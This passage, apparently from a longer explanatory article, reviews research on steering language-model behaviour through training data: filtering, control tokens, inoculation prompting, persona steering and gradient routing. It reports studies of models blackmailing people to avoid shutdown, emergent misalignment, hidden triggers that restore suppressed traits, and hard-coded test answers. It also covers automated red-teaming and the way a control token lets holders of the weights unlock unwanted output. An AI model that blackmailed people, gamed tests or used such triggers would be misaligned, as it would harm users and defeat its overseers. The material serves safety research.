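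None of this makes filtering more harmful to the model, which is the usual objection. Being able to restore the missing knowledge with little training can even help a developer that keeps its weights private. It could offer the filtered model to the public and train a copy further on the missing data for scientists it has vetted. Rathi and Radford suggest the same arrangement for language models.

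### Hacking and coding

Moonshot's filter against hacking was much less effective, probably because of when the company applied it and what it was trying to remove. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a post-trained version of Kimi K3, whose pretraining was already complete. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) also notes that the two models share a base and differ mainly in their later training. So when Moonshot removed cyber-related data, as AsiaOne reported, it presumably changed only that later training. Whatever Kimi K3 had learned about software flaws from the web was still in its parameters.

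K3.1 Pro scored 81.0 percent on Moonshot's own hacking test with these measures, instead of 90.5 percent. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the older Kimi K3's score as 33 percent. Without the measures, the new training would have raised the score by 57.5 points, so they prevented about a sixth of the gain, or 9.5 points. Nearly all the improvement in hacking seems to have come from training with no obvious connection to it.

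That training was largely reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success, and it covered hundreds of fields. Moonshot reports large gains in programming. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of practical command-line work, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 percent, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 58.2. So the filter can't have harmed the model's coding much. Because hacking and programming overlap so much, Moonshot could probably have lowered the hacking score further by removing more programming tasks, but many customers want the model for programming.

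### When filtering is cheap

How much a developer loses by filtering out a subject depends mostly on whether the subject is separable, meaning that a model can do without it and still learn everything else the developer cares about. Viral proteins are a nearly ideal case. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some groups of viruses, their models with 650 million parameters mostly got worse at those groups and not at the others. Medicine is a little harder to separate because it shares so much with biology, and weapons-related chemistry is harder still. In Anthropic's experiment, the main loss from an overly strict threshold was harmless chemistry and biology. Hacking is barely separable from programming, and toxicity appears in novels, court reports and political arguments, so a strict toxicity filter removes some of every kind of text.

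Separability also hinders attackers, because if the rest of the corpus can't teach the model the missing subject, other data won't easily restore it. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on Wikipedia text, the models' scores on dangerous biology did not rise, whereas circuit breaking quickly stopped working under the same treatment. Results for the protein models were less clear-cut. Fine-tuning on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins alone raised the filtered model's average correlation on viral mutations from 0.141 to 0.214, recovering 63 percent of the loss from filtering. The same fine-tuning improved the unfiltered model by less, but it still scored 0.091 higher than the filtered one.

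A developer also needs a precise oracle, and a good score on a test set doesn't guarantee one. Chen and colleagues tried adding Claude 3.5 Sonnet, their most accurate classifier, as a second check on the documents the small model had flagged. The resulting filter did not reduce dangerous knowledge and may have slightly increased it. They suspect the cause was their test set, which consisted of answers Claude had written to exam questions, some harmless and some dangerous, and which looked quite different from real web pages.

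Rathi and Radford measured the effect of errors by randomly flipping some of their classifier's labels. Even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective when the classifier was accurate, but further errors made little difference when it was already poor. A developer with a mediocre classifier can compensate by lowering the threshold and deleting more. This removes nearly all of the unwanted subject but only part of everything else, so larger models can still learn the harmless material from what is left. But the usual objection holds here, because deleting more raised the loss on non-medical text for every model in their experiment.

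A precise classifier is easier to get for tokens than for documents. Rathi and Radford trained a token classifier by having a language model label whole documents and giving every token its document's label. It did only slightly worse than one trained on proper token labels. They also trained strong classifiers on labels from weak ones. The strong classifier outperformed the weak one when labeling tokens but did worse than it when labeling documents. A plausible reason is that a common word such as "the" appears in both medical and non-medical documents, so the token classifier can learn to ignore it even though many of the word's labels are wrong.

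Finally, the developer needs more data than it plans to use. Chen and colleagues kept their training set the same size by drawing from a larger pool, and O'Brien and colleagues needed to repeat only a small part of their corpus. They could also replace dangerous documents with other biology documents because there were plenty. A developer with a few thousand fine-tuning examples has no such reserve. If a tenth of them are about the unwanted subject, the developer will have to find replacements elsewhere.

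## Keeping the data and labelling it

Developers can also leave unwanted text in the corpus and label it. In this method, called conditional training, the model learns the text together with its label, and the developer then asks only for text with the opposite label. Conditional training removes no data and makes some use of the negative examples, so in principle it avoids both parts of Meng and colleagues' objection to filtering.

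### Control tokens

The oracle first scores every segment of every document, a segment being a sentence of prose or a line of code. The developer adds two control tokens to the model's vocabulary, one for good segments and one for bad, and puts one of them in front of each segment according to its score. Training then runs on the whole corpus as usual. If $c^i$ is the control token for segment $x^i$, training maximizes

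$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \log \pi_\theta(c^1, x^1, c^2, x^2, \ldots, c^n, x^n)$$

The training objective is the ordinary log-probability of a document with labels in its text. To generate text, the developer starts with the token that labels text as good and prevents the model from producing the one that labels it as bad.

Suppose a forum post reads, "Nobody asked you, moron. The router needs a firmware update." A document filter that averages the sentence scores would probably delete the whole post. Conditional training keeps it, with a bad token before the first sentence and a good token before the second. The model learns the advice about the router, and it learns to associate insults with the bad token. It also gets an example of a civil sentence right after an abusive one, a kind of example that filtering makes scarce. Masking the loss on the insult would keep the advice too, but the model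 would get no practice at predicting insults.

The control tokens are part of the text that the model has to predict, so it also learns to guess from the context whether the next sentence will be good or bad. Left to choose its own tokens, it would be no more polite than an ordinary model. In any given context, the probability of a sentence $x$ splits into two parts:

$$\pi(x) = \pi(\text{good})\,\pi(x \mid \text{good}) + \pi(\text{bad})\,\pi(x \mid \text{bad})$$

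If nine out of ten replies to abuse in the corpus are rude, a model that has learned the corpus well will respond to abuse by producing a bad token, followed by a rude reply, about 90 percent of the time. The improvement comes entirely from the developer setting the token to good, so the model samples only from $\pi(x \mid \text{good})$.

Labels can't supply examples that the corpus lacks. The customer-service data still has only one calm reply to an abusive customer, although the nine rude replies under the opposite label at least show the model what the good token rules out in that situation. Labelling also doesn't remove the oracle's errors. An insult it misses gets a good token, and the model may write similar insults when asked for good text. Harmless text it flags by mistake stays in the training set, which is better than losing it. But if the oracle tends to flag African American English,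 the model will presumably learn to read the dialect but avoid writing it.

Labelling training text is older than its use for safety. In *CTRL* (2019), Keskar and colleagues trained a model on raw text with a control code in front. The model had 1.6 billion parameters and about 50 codes, according to *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019), which used it as a baseline. The codes came from structure the text already had, mainly its source. *BOLD* (2021), a benchmark for bias in generated text, traces one code to English Wikipedia and two others, "Opinion" and "Thought", to forums on Reddit. Users could combine the code for reviews with a high or low rating to get praise or complaints, which is close to using a token that marks text as good or bad.

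Korbak and colleagues used an oracle to assign the labels instead. They found that putting a token before each sentence or line worked much better than putting one before each document, presumably because a label for a whole document is wrong for many of its sentences.

### Filtering and conditional training compared

Korbak and colleagues' 2023 experiments compared filtering directly with several ways of keeping the data, though the models were tiny by today's standards. They had the architecture of the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) and were trained on 3.32 billion tokens. The team tried to control three attributes: toxicity, personal data and bad Python style. They measured toxicity with Detoxify and personal data with Scrubadub, a program that finds names, addresses, card numbers and the like. For Python style, they used a standard tool that counts violations of the language's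 official style guide. The toxicity and personal data experiments used documents from the Pile, and the style experiment used Python files from GitHub.

"Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences" compared plain training with five other objectives for each attribute. Two were conditional training and filtering. The third, unlikelihood loss, lowers the probability of the tokens in bad segments. The fourth, reward-weighted regression, multiplies each segment's log-probability by $\exp(R/\beta)$, where $R$ is the segment's reward and $\beta$ is a constant, so that better segments count for more. The fifth, advantage-weighted regression, replaces $R$ with the difference between the reward and the model's predicted reward.

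Conditional training reduced toxicity the most. Korbak and colleagues drew 4,096 samples from each model without a prompt and averaged the samples' Detoxify scores. The average was 0.0141 with plain training and 0.0011 with conditional training, a reduction of 92 percent. The score was still falling when training ended. Filtering came first or second on all three attributes and beat conditional training on Python style.

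The two regression methods barely reduced toxicity, likely in part because they changed the sentences' weights so little. In the toxicity experiment, $\beta$ was 1 and the reward was the negative of the toxicity score, so a sentence with the highest possible toxicity score still counted 37 percent as much as a perfectly clean one.

The case against filtering in these experiments is about capability. On personal data and Python style, the filtered models ended up furthest from GPT-3 (or, for code, its relative Codex), as measured by KL divergence. The results on tasks are less clear. The table shows average scores on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, after Korbak and colleagues fine-tuned each model on them.

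| Objective | GLUE, toxicity models | GLUE, personal-data models |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Conditional training | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Filtering | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| Unlikelihood loss | 68.8 | 72.9 |
| Advantage-weighted regression | 66.0 | 72.7 |
| Reward-weighted regression | 58.2 | 70.1 |

Filtering lowered the score by about one point, which is small compared with the severe handicap that Korbak and colleagues warned of in their introduction. Even repeated fine-tuning runs of the same model typically differed by half a point or more. Filtering also lowered accuracy on LAMBADA, while conditional training slightly raised it. The regression methods' very low scores in the toxicity column may be due mostly to their batch size rather than their objectives. Both used batches 16 times as large as the other methods' in that experiment, so they made far fewer updates on the same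 amount of text. They did much better with ordinary batches in the personal-data experiment.

On code, the ranking was partly reversed. Every method for controlling style hurt performance on HumanEval, which runs tests on short programs written by a model. Only filtering matched plain training on pass@100, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in 100 attempts. The filtered model was therefore the best of the controlled models at solving problems, even though it was the furthest from Codex by KL divergence. This is a good reason not to treat KL divergence as a measure of ability.

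The thresholds in the toxicity experiment were also very low, at about 0.0006 for a sentence in conditional training and 0.0008 for a document's average in filtering, so they probably caught a lot of harmless text. Filtering removes this text, while conditional training keeps it but mislabels it, so strict thresholds favour conditional training. Korbak and colleagues tuned the threshold for each method, but a developer who wanted to target only the worst abuse would be choosing between the two methods at higher thresholds.

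### Adversarial prompts and late starts

A model that behaves well without a prompt may still misbehave when someone tries to provoke it. Testing a model by trying to provoke it is called red-teaming, and Korbak and colleagues automated it with an early version of OpenAI's InstructGPT. They scored each prompt in a starting pool by how badly the tested model responded to it on average. They then showed InstructGPT four of the prompts, favouring those that drew the worst responses, and asked it to write more. After ten rounds, the pool contained prompts tailored to the tested model's weaknesses.

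Conditional training and filtering held up best overall. On toxicity and personal data, the responses of the conditionally trained models scored up to ten times better than those of the plain models, even after ten rounds. The worst insult found against the plain model produced replies with an average toxicity of 0.96, compared with 0.16 for the worst one against conditional training. Unlikelihood loss had an even lower worst case, 0.008, but was the least robust method on personal data. No method made a model safe against this kind of search, since scores were still getting worse in the tenth round. The worst prompt found against the conditional model on personal data, a list of email addresses, drew out more of that data than the worst one found against the plain model.

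They also tested adding the labels only late in training. For personal data, conditional training from the start brought the rate down to 0.0013 items per character, or about one in every 770 characters. The rate was 0.0018 when they trained normally on the first half of the data and labelled only the second half, and 0.0023 when they labelled only the last tenth. Even a tenth of the data is much more than fine-tuning usually gets. The models with late labels also failed much sooner under red-teaming.

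If every sentence in the training data has a control token, ordinary text without tokens differs from what the model was trained on. Leaving the tokens off a random 1 percent of sentences slightly improved the match with GPT-3 and hardly affected behaviour. Korbak and colleagues mention that Google's PaLM 2 got good results on toxicity with control tokens in only a fraction of its training data, so the oracle may not have to score the entire corpus.

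### Safety Pretraining

In 2025, Maini and colleagues applied the idea to larger models, with 1.7 billion parameters, but labelled only the harmful text. They inserted a special tag at random positions in it, amounting to 5 percent of its length. Because the tag can appear anywhere in a harmful passage, the probability the model assigns to it as the next token becomes a running estimate of how harmful the text is so far.

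Their generation method, SafeBeam, uses this estimate. It keeps several candidate continuations and extends each by one token in several ways. It then checks how likely the tag would be after each extension, discards the half where the tag is most likely, and keeps the most probable continuations from the rest. Even in plainly harmful text, the tag should have a probability of only about 5 percent, because that is how often it appears in training. SafeBeam ranks the candidates against each other, so it doesn't need a fixed cut-off for what counts as dangerous. It requires extra computation at every step, whereas conditional training needs only a token at the start.

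The tags are one part of a larger recipe, which also includes the rewritten pages and refusal dialogues described earlier, and "moral education" texts that turn those dialogues into articles on why the request was harmful. Maini and colleagues added the parts one at a time. Each time, they gave the resulting model ordinary safety training, fine-tuned it on school mathematics, and then counted how often it complied with harmful requests. The fine-tuning matters because all the models refused almost everything right after safety training, and differences appeared only once further fine-tuning had weakened the safety training. The benchmark column gives the average score on nine tests of general ability, which they report for only some of the steps.

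| Training data | Harmful requests that succeeded | Benchmark average |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| Rewritten harmful text added | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| Refusals added | 25.1% | |
| Moral education added | 20.0% | 42.9% |
| Tags and SafeBeam added | 8.4% | |

The second row, a strict filter, is the most interesting result for the objection to filtering. The filter lowered the benchmark average by only 0.1 points, so it did almost no general damage. But the model became somewhat easier to misuse. Maini and colleagues say this is because it never saw unsafe patterns and so didn't learn how to respond to them. If they are right, the harm came from losing the negative examples, not from losing text in general. The increase in misuse is only 5 points, though, and may be partly chance. The gains from the added texts are much larger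 and don't depend on that comparison.

Maini and colleagues also warn that training on safe text alone risks losing factual knowledge, but their results show little sign of it. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, the score fell from 35.2 to 34.6 percent with the filter and to 33.0 percent after they added the rewritten text. A follow-up, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), found the opposite pattern, with a TriviaQA score of 6.0 percent for the model trained only on safe text and 12.7 percent for the one that had the rewritten text, refusals and tags from the start. This disagreement between similar experiments suggests that neither difference is reliable.

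The follow-up varied when the additions began. Each model trained only on safe text for the first 0, 20, 60 or 100 percent of its 600 billion tokens. With ordinary sampling, the models that received the additions after 20 or 60 percent were the safest immediately after pretraining, and the one that never received them was the least safe. With SafeBeam, including the additions from the beginning worked best, probably because the model had longer to learn what the tag means. Models that started later also saw less of the added data, but quantity can't fully explain the results with ordinary sampling, because the safest models saw intermediate amounts.

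Adding tags only during fine-tuning was much less effective. When Maini and colleagues tried it on a normally pretrained model, about 30 percent of harmful requests succeeded after further training on mathematics, compared with about 8 percent when the tags had been used since pretraining. This fits Korbak and colleagues' results for labels added late, and it is a drawback for developers who start from someone else's pretrained model.

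### Adding examples of good behaviour

In 2026, two groups tried to change how models behave in the role of an AI by adding training documents about well-behaved AI systems. For *Alignment Pretraining*, one group pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters and tested them on 4,174 short scenarios, each offering a choice between an acceptable and an unacceptable action. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. The model trained on unfiltered text chose the unacceptable action in 45 percent of the scenarios drawn from articles. Filtering out most text about AI, which removed about 9 percent of the corpus, lowered the rate to 31 percent. Keeping all the text and adding about 1 percent synthetic documents in which AIs behave well lowered it to 9 percent.

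These figures overstate the benefit of the added documents, because the researchers wrote them to match those same scenarios, with about 2,800 documents for each one. The 1,503 scenarios from textbooks, for which they generated no documents, give a fairer comparison. On those, the unfiltered model chose the unacceptable action 40 percent of the time, the filtered model 22 percent and the model with added documents 6 percent. Adding documents still worked better than filtering, but the textbook scenarios cover similar themes, and choosing between two written options is very different from acting well over a long task.

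Filtering the data as well as adding documents made little further difference. The benefit of the added documents lasted through later training. After the same fine-tuning and preference optimization, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model chose badly in 34 percent of the article scenarios and the model with added documents in 9 percent. Adding the documents late achieved most of the effect. After fine-tuning and without that instruction, a model given 500 million tokens of these documents at the very end of pretraining chose badly in 15.2 percent of scenarios, compared with 13.2 percent for a model given ten times as much throughout.

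The models with added documents scored lower on capability tests than the filtered model. The finished unfiltered model averaged 49 percent on seven benchmarks, the filtered one 48 percent, and the models with added documents 45 to 47 percent. The largest drops were on easy science questions, from 85 to 74 percent, and on a test of physical common sense, from 66 to 55 percent, both in the model that had the documents throughout pretraining. The researchers had the budget for only one run of each kind, so some of this may be noise, but their results don't support the idea that keeping the data and adding to it harms capability less than filtering does.

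Anthropic has used a similar method on its commercial models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) start from a test in which an AI learns that it will be shut down and finds private information it could use for blackmail. They suspected that older Claude models blackmailed people because their safety training consisted almost entirely of chats, so in other situations the models fell back on how AIs behave in their pretraining text, much of it science fiction. In another test, the model misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

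Kutasov and colleagues continued training a base model on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why) and on fictional stories about admirable AIs. Then they fine-tuned it on ordinary chats. With a large set of these documents, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. The improvement lasted through reinforcement learning. They didn't test removing the science fiction instead, so their results don't show whether adding good examples works better than filtering.

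Another of their experiments tested a kind of filter. They generated tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI faces a temptation much like those in their tests, and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which it resisted. Fine-tuning on these lowered the average rate of bad behaviour across three tests only from 22 to 15 percent. When they instructed the model to reason openly about ethics in its answers, and again kept only the good ones, fine-tuning lowered the rate to about 3 percent. Both sets showed the right action every time, but the first lacked reasons for it, which no filter on actions could have added.

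### Why a warning doesn't work like a control token

Marking bad examples in plain language would be simpler, as a textbook does when it prints faulty code under the words "do not use". Enkhbayar (2025) tested this in *Learning from Negative Examples* by fine-tuning a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on insecure programs mixed with clean code. Some versions of the training data presented the insecure code as correct, and others surrounded it with explicit warnings. Enkhbayar then asked each model for new programs, such as database queries, in which the same mistakes could occur.

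| Fine-tuning data | Insecure programs |
|---|---|
| None | 16.7% |
| Insecure code, no warning | 83.3% |
| Insecure code with warnings | 76.7% |
| Descriptions of the flaws, without code | 33.3% |
| Passing mentions in stories and news | 23.3% |
| Secure code only | 10.0% |

The warnings made no significant difference. Every rate in the table is a multiple of one thirtieth, so the samples were probably only 30 programs per model. A moderate benefit could go undetected in samples that small, but a rate of 76.7 percent is still clearly a failure.

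Conditional training also puts a mark in front of bad text and trains on both. The two results are consistent because the methods differed at generation. The model trained on warnings had learned that a request for code leads to a warning and that a warning leads to insecure code, so it included the warning in every program it wrote. In terms of the earlier formula, the warning was a bad token that the model could generate, and it did so every time. If Korbak and colleagues had let their models generate their own control tokens, those models would have labelled their toxic text but kept writing it at about the usual rate.

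A control token works because the developer sets it. Every segment, good or bad, has a separate symbol before it, and software can insert one kind and block the other. A prose warning has no counterpart for good examples, so the clean code in Enkhbayar's data carried no consistent mark that a user could ask for later. An instruction to write secure code didn't help, perhaps because nothing in the fine-tuning had tied those words to the secure examples. Telling the model that its training might be compromised did bring the rate to zero, so the right words can work, but a developer would have to find them by trial and error. Enkhbayar didn't report the most direct test, which would be to prevent the model from writing the warning and see whether the insecure code disappeared too.

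Enkhbayar's explanation is that the model doesn't distinguish describing a flaw from committing one. The evidence comes from a different model, Google's Gemma 2 2B, in which the same internal features were active when it wrote insecure code with and without a warning. This is unsurprising because the code is the same in both cases, and it doesn't show that a model can't learn the distinction from reliable labels.

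The rewritten pages and refusals in Safety Pretraining have no switch either, but they work because the harmful continuation is gone. A refusal dialogue shows a harmful request followed by a polite refusal, so a model that imitates it refuses. The warned-against code was included in full, so a model that imitated it wrote insecure programs. Enkhbayar's results fit this explanation, since descriptions of the flaws without any code did far less harm. Inoculation prompting, which puts a request for the bad behaviour before each bad example in fine-tuning, keeps the harmful continuation and so depends, like a control token, on what the developer puts in the prompt later.

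Other people might also be able to use the switch that a developer builds into a model. *Efficient Switchable Safety Control in LLMs via Magic-Token-Guided Co-Training* (2025) fine-tunes one model to give a good answer, a bad answer or a refusal to the same request, depending on which of three random strings comes first. The operator's server adds the string where users can't see it, so guessing the one for bad answers would be like guessing a password. This protection lasts only while the model stays on the operator's computers and the strings stay secret. Anyone who downloads a conditionally trained model can put the bad token before a prompt and get the kind of text the developer wanted to avoid, whereas a filtered model would need more training first.

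## Keeping the data while preventing the model from adopting the trait

A training example that shows bad behaviour often contains something useful as well. In the customer-service data, the nine rude replies may explain the refund policy well, and a filter that removes them deletes the explanation too. Since 2024, researchers have tried several ways of training on such examples without making the trait part of the model's normal behaviour. These methods require changes only during training, whereas conditional training also needs a control token in every later prompt.

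Most of these methods supply the trait from a source that the developer can later remove, such as an instruction, a vector added to the activations, or a group of parameters. This should work because a training step raises a token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. If the model gives a rude word a probability of 0.02, the increase is proportional to 0.98. If the removable source has already raised the probability to 0.9, the increase is proportional to only 0.1, and the rest of the model has much less to learn from the rudeness.

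### Inoculation prompting

The simplest removable source is a sentence. In inoculation prompting, the developer adds an instruction $q$ that asks for the trait to each training prompt $x$, leaves the response $y$ as it was, and fine-tunes the model to maximize

$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid q, x)$$

After training, the developer drops $q$, so users get responses from $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) tried this on GPT-4.1 with answers to school math problems rewritten in capitalized Spanish. When they fine-tuned the model on these answers without an instruction, it also answered unrelated questions in capitalized Spanish. When they put "You always speak in Spanish" before each training example, the model almost never answered those questions in Spanish but still often used capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model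 rarely used capitals but still often answered in Spanish.

No filter could have done this, because every example was in Spanish. In a second dataset, half the answers were in Spanish and half in French. A model fine-tuned on it unchanged answered in Spanish about 60 percent of the time. Adding the instruction to the Spanish half produced a model that reliably answered in French, but deleting that half would presumably have worked just as well. Inoculation has an advantage over filtering mainly when the same examples contain both wanted and unwanted traits.

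A more serious use is to reduce emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on something narrow, such as insecure code, also starts to praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice. Tan and colleagues found that training with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced this effect on three datasets, one of which contained only odd tastes in art and music. The models trained on insecure code still wrote insecure code, perhaps because the instruction described general malice rather than the coding flaws.

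The instruction has to describe the trait. An instruction that closely resembled a successful one but didn't mention the flaws in the code had no effect. In another test, a Qwen model was first taught that someone called Bob speaks Spanish. After that training, but not before it, "You are Bob" inoculated the model against Spanish about as well as a direct request for Spanish. This supports the idea that inoculation works by making the model expect the trait. The same test with Alice, who writes in capitals, worked less well, so the explanation is probably incomplete.

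In *Inoculation Prompting*, a separate paper with the same main title, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at whether models still learn the useful part of the data. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on Python solutions that all cheated by hard-coding the answer to the one test shown. With two of the four inoculation instructions they tried, the model did better than before training. They suggest that it learned correct syntax and how to follow instructions from the cheating examples.

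Another experiment tested toxicity, using replies from a Reddit debating forum selected for being both persuasive and toxic. A toxicity filter would have deleted most of this dataset. Four of five inoculation instructions, such as a request for a very mean and disrespectful reply, made the model less toxic than training it normally and then adding a safety instruction. These four also made it slightly more persuasive. The fifth, which asked for a reply that would trigger a moderation system, did not work.

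Before training, a developer can compare candidate instructions by measuring how strongly each one brings out the trait. In four tests, the instructions that brought it out more strongly also tended to work better as inoculations, with correlation coefficients from 0.57 to 0.90. Small changes in wording can still weaken the effect. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" made a model less likely to agree with users' mistakes, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" removed much of the benefit. Preliminary experiments also suggested that longer training weakens the protection.

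Training on clean data with the instruction added did not significantly harm performance on the tasks, though on the Reddit data it made the model worse at following instructions. A developer who knows which trait to name could therefore add the instruction to every example in a dataset, without needing a way to identify the bad ones.

### How inoculated traits return

The inoculated model still learns to show the trait on request. In two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested, inoculation increased compliance with requests for the unwanted behaviour. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that the trait can also return when nobody asks for it. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" instruction and then tested it with ordinary system prompts. The prompt "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" brought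 out misaligned answers, but it had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

In another experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that fit Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a fondness for Wagner, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. The 90 questions all asked for an unusual answer format. When asked its name in that format, the model said it was Hitler 31 percent of the time. Inoculation with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" lowered the rate to 1 percent or less in seven of ten training runs. But when they included the instruction in the test prompt, the rate in the successfully inoculated models rose to nearly 100 percent. Even with an instruction *never* to adopt unexpected characters, these models said they were Hitler at substantial rates.

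A differently worded inoculation was about answering personal questions as a well-known 20th-century person might, and it suppressed the persona in every run. Only instructions very close to that wording brought the persona back. Some wordings evidently create much narrower triggers than others, but a developer can't tell which kind they have chosen by testing without a system prompt.

Training a model on its own responses may help. If the model wrote the bad answers itself when given the instruction, the instruction already accounts for them and the model has little left to learn. Dubiński and colleagues tested this with trivia questions and deliberately wrong answers. With the inoculation instruction in place, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 21.6 percent of the time after training on another model's wrong answers and 11.6 percent after training on its own. Related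 but harmless instructions no longer triggered any misalignment after training on its own answers. The same change helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B. Including the reasoning that led to each answer also reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

Dubiński and colleagues report that Anthropic has used inoculation prompting while training its production models with reinforcement learning, where a model probably does learn from its own answers and reasoning. Their experiments used only supervised fine-tuning, so they don't show how often hidden triggers survive in Anthropic's production models.

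A filter that misses some bad examples can leave the same kind of trigger. When insecure code made up 20 percent of GPT-4o's fine-tuning data, the model gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4 percent of the time, but 22.3 percent of the time when it was also told to format the answer as a Python string. Some of the effect remained with only 5 percent insecure code. Deleting most of the bad examples may therefore produce a model that passes the usual tests but misbehaves in contexts resembling the missed examples.

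### Preventative steering

Instead of asking for the trait in words, a developer can add it directly to the model's activations. Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced this method in 2025, along with persona vectors, which are directions in activation space that correspond to traits such as sycophancy. Starting from a description of the trait, they collect responses that show it and responses that don't, then subtract the average activations:

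$$v = \overline{h}_{\text{with trait}} - \overline{h}_{\text{without trait}}$$

Li and colleagues steered their models away from toxicity while the models were generating text. Preventative steering instead moves the activations toward the unwanted trait, and only during training. At one layer, the developer replaces the activations $h$ with $h + cv$, where $v$ is the vector for the trait and $c$ sets the strength, fine-tunes on the flawed data, and then stops adding the vector. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the model then doesn't have to shift toward the trait to fit the data.

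Suppose fitting the data requires moving the activations 10 units toward sycophancy. If the vector supplies 8, the weights need to supply only 2, and the finished model is 2 units more sycophantic instead of 10. If the vector supplies 12, the weights learn to move the activations 2 units away from sycophancy. But a trait may depend on more than one direction, and then the weights can still learn whatever the vector leaves out.

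*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on three models and found that it works only partly. Without steering, fine-tuning on data full of sycophancy or hallucination raised the rate at which the models showed the trait from 4–34 percent to 89–100 percent. The table shows how much of the trait remained with the strongest steering, and how often the models complied with harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety test.

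| Model | Trait in the data | Trait shown, strongest steering | Harmful requests that succeeded, no steering | Same, strongest steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Sycophancy | 59.8% | 20% | 14% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophancy | 27.9% | 8.2% | 11.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Sycophancy | 76.4% | 48% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Hallucination | 77.3% | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Hallucination | 94.6% | 61.0% | 22.0% |
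| Qwen2.5-14B | Hallucination | 70.0% | 91.2% | 6.3% |

Steering hardly reduced general ability, with MMLU scores varying by at most 2.1 percentage points across steering strengths. But only the sycophancy result for Llama is close to what a developer would want. Steering against hallucination mostly affected the models' willingness to refuse harmful requests. Tang and colleagues suspect that the hallucination data had damaged refusals and that steering counteracted the damage. This would be another case of entanglement, though one that benefited safety. Each result comes from a single run, and the researchers guessed which layer to steer in the largest model by scaling up from the smaller Qwen model.

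### Concept ablation fine-tuning

Casademunt and colleagues (2025) proposed the opposite change to the activations. In concept ablation fine-tuning, the developer finds a direction for the unwanted concept and removes it during training. With $v$ for that direction, scaled to length 1, the activations become

$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v$$

The model then can't use the concept at that layer and must fit the data another way. If the direction represents malice, for example, a model trained on insecure code can learn the coding habits but can't lower its loss by becoming more malicious there. The projection also removes the component along $v$ from the gradient that flows back to earlier layers, so training doesn't push those layers to produce more of the concept through that path. After fine-tuning, the developer stops removing the direction, and the model can use the concept again at its old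 strength.

Ablation depends on finding the right direction. If the model also represents malice along other directions, or can rebuild it in later layers, training can still instill the trait that way. If the direction overlaps with a useful concept, removing it also hinders the model from learning that concept. Unlike a steering vector, ablation doesn't supply the trait, so examples that the model can't predict without the trait continue to produce gradients on the remaining parameters throughout training.

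### Gradient routing

A developer can also confine what the model learns from flagged data to parameters that will later be deleted. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, do this by changing the gradients, the calculated adjustments to the parameters. The network processes the flagged text, but a mask blocks or weakens the adjustments everywhere except in a designated region. In the strict version by Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, called selective gradient masking, the treatment of each example depends on its label:

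| Label | Designated parameters while the model reads | Parameters that change |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted | On | Designated only |
| Confidently clean | Off | All others |
| Uncertain or unlabelled | On | All |

Training on the clean examples gets the rest of the network to work without the designated parameters, which the developer sets to zero when training ends. These parameters can be a small part of the model. In the main experiment of Shilov and colleagues, they were one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units in each block.

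Cloud and colleagues first compared routing with filtering on children's stories, using a model with 28 million parameters. They tried to remove the model's knowledge of stories that mentioned forests or trees, which made up a fifth of the data, and varied how many of these stories were labeled. When some labels were missing, routing removed more of this knowledge than filtering did, even after the models were retrained on 64 forest stories. When all the labels were present, filtering was the most robust method. Routing also made the model worse at the other stories, in proportion to how much data was routed.

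The damage was more obvious in a model with 0.7 billion parameters. For this model, the researchers routed only 20 virology-related tokens, such as "virus" and "vaccine", and then deleted the designated region. The loss rose by 1.69 on dangerous biology and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the deletion initially harmed the whole model. Brief further training on web text repaired most of the damage. After the researchers also retrained the model on two biology documents to try to restore the knowledge, the loss was still 0.18 above its original level on biology but only 0.03 above it on web text.

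They tested behaviour as well as knowledge, in a small game where an agent should reach a diamond and avoid a ghost. Only some training episodes were labelled with which of the two the agent had reached. They routed the labelled episodes to a diamond module or a ghost module, and used the diamond module after training. With labels for 5 percent of the game's end squares, this agent did about as well as agents trained by other methods with six times as many labels. One of those methods filtered out the unlabelled episodes.

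### Why routing tolerates missed labels

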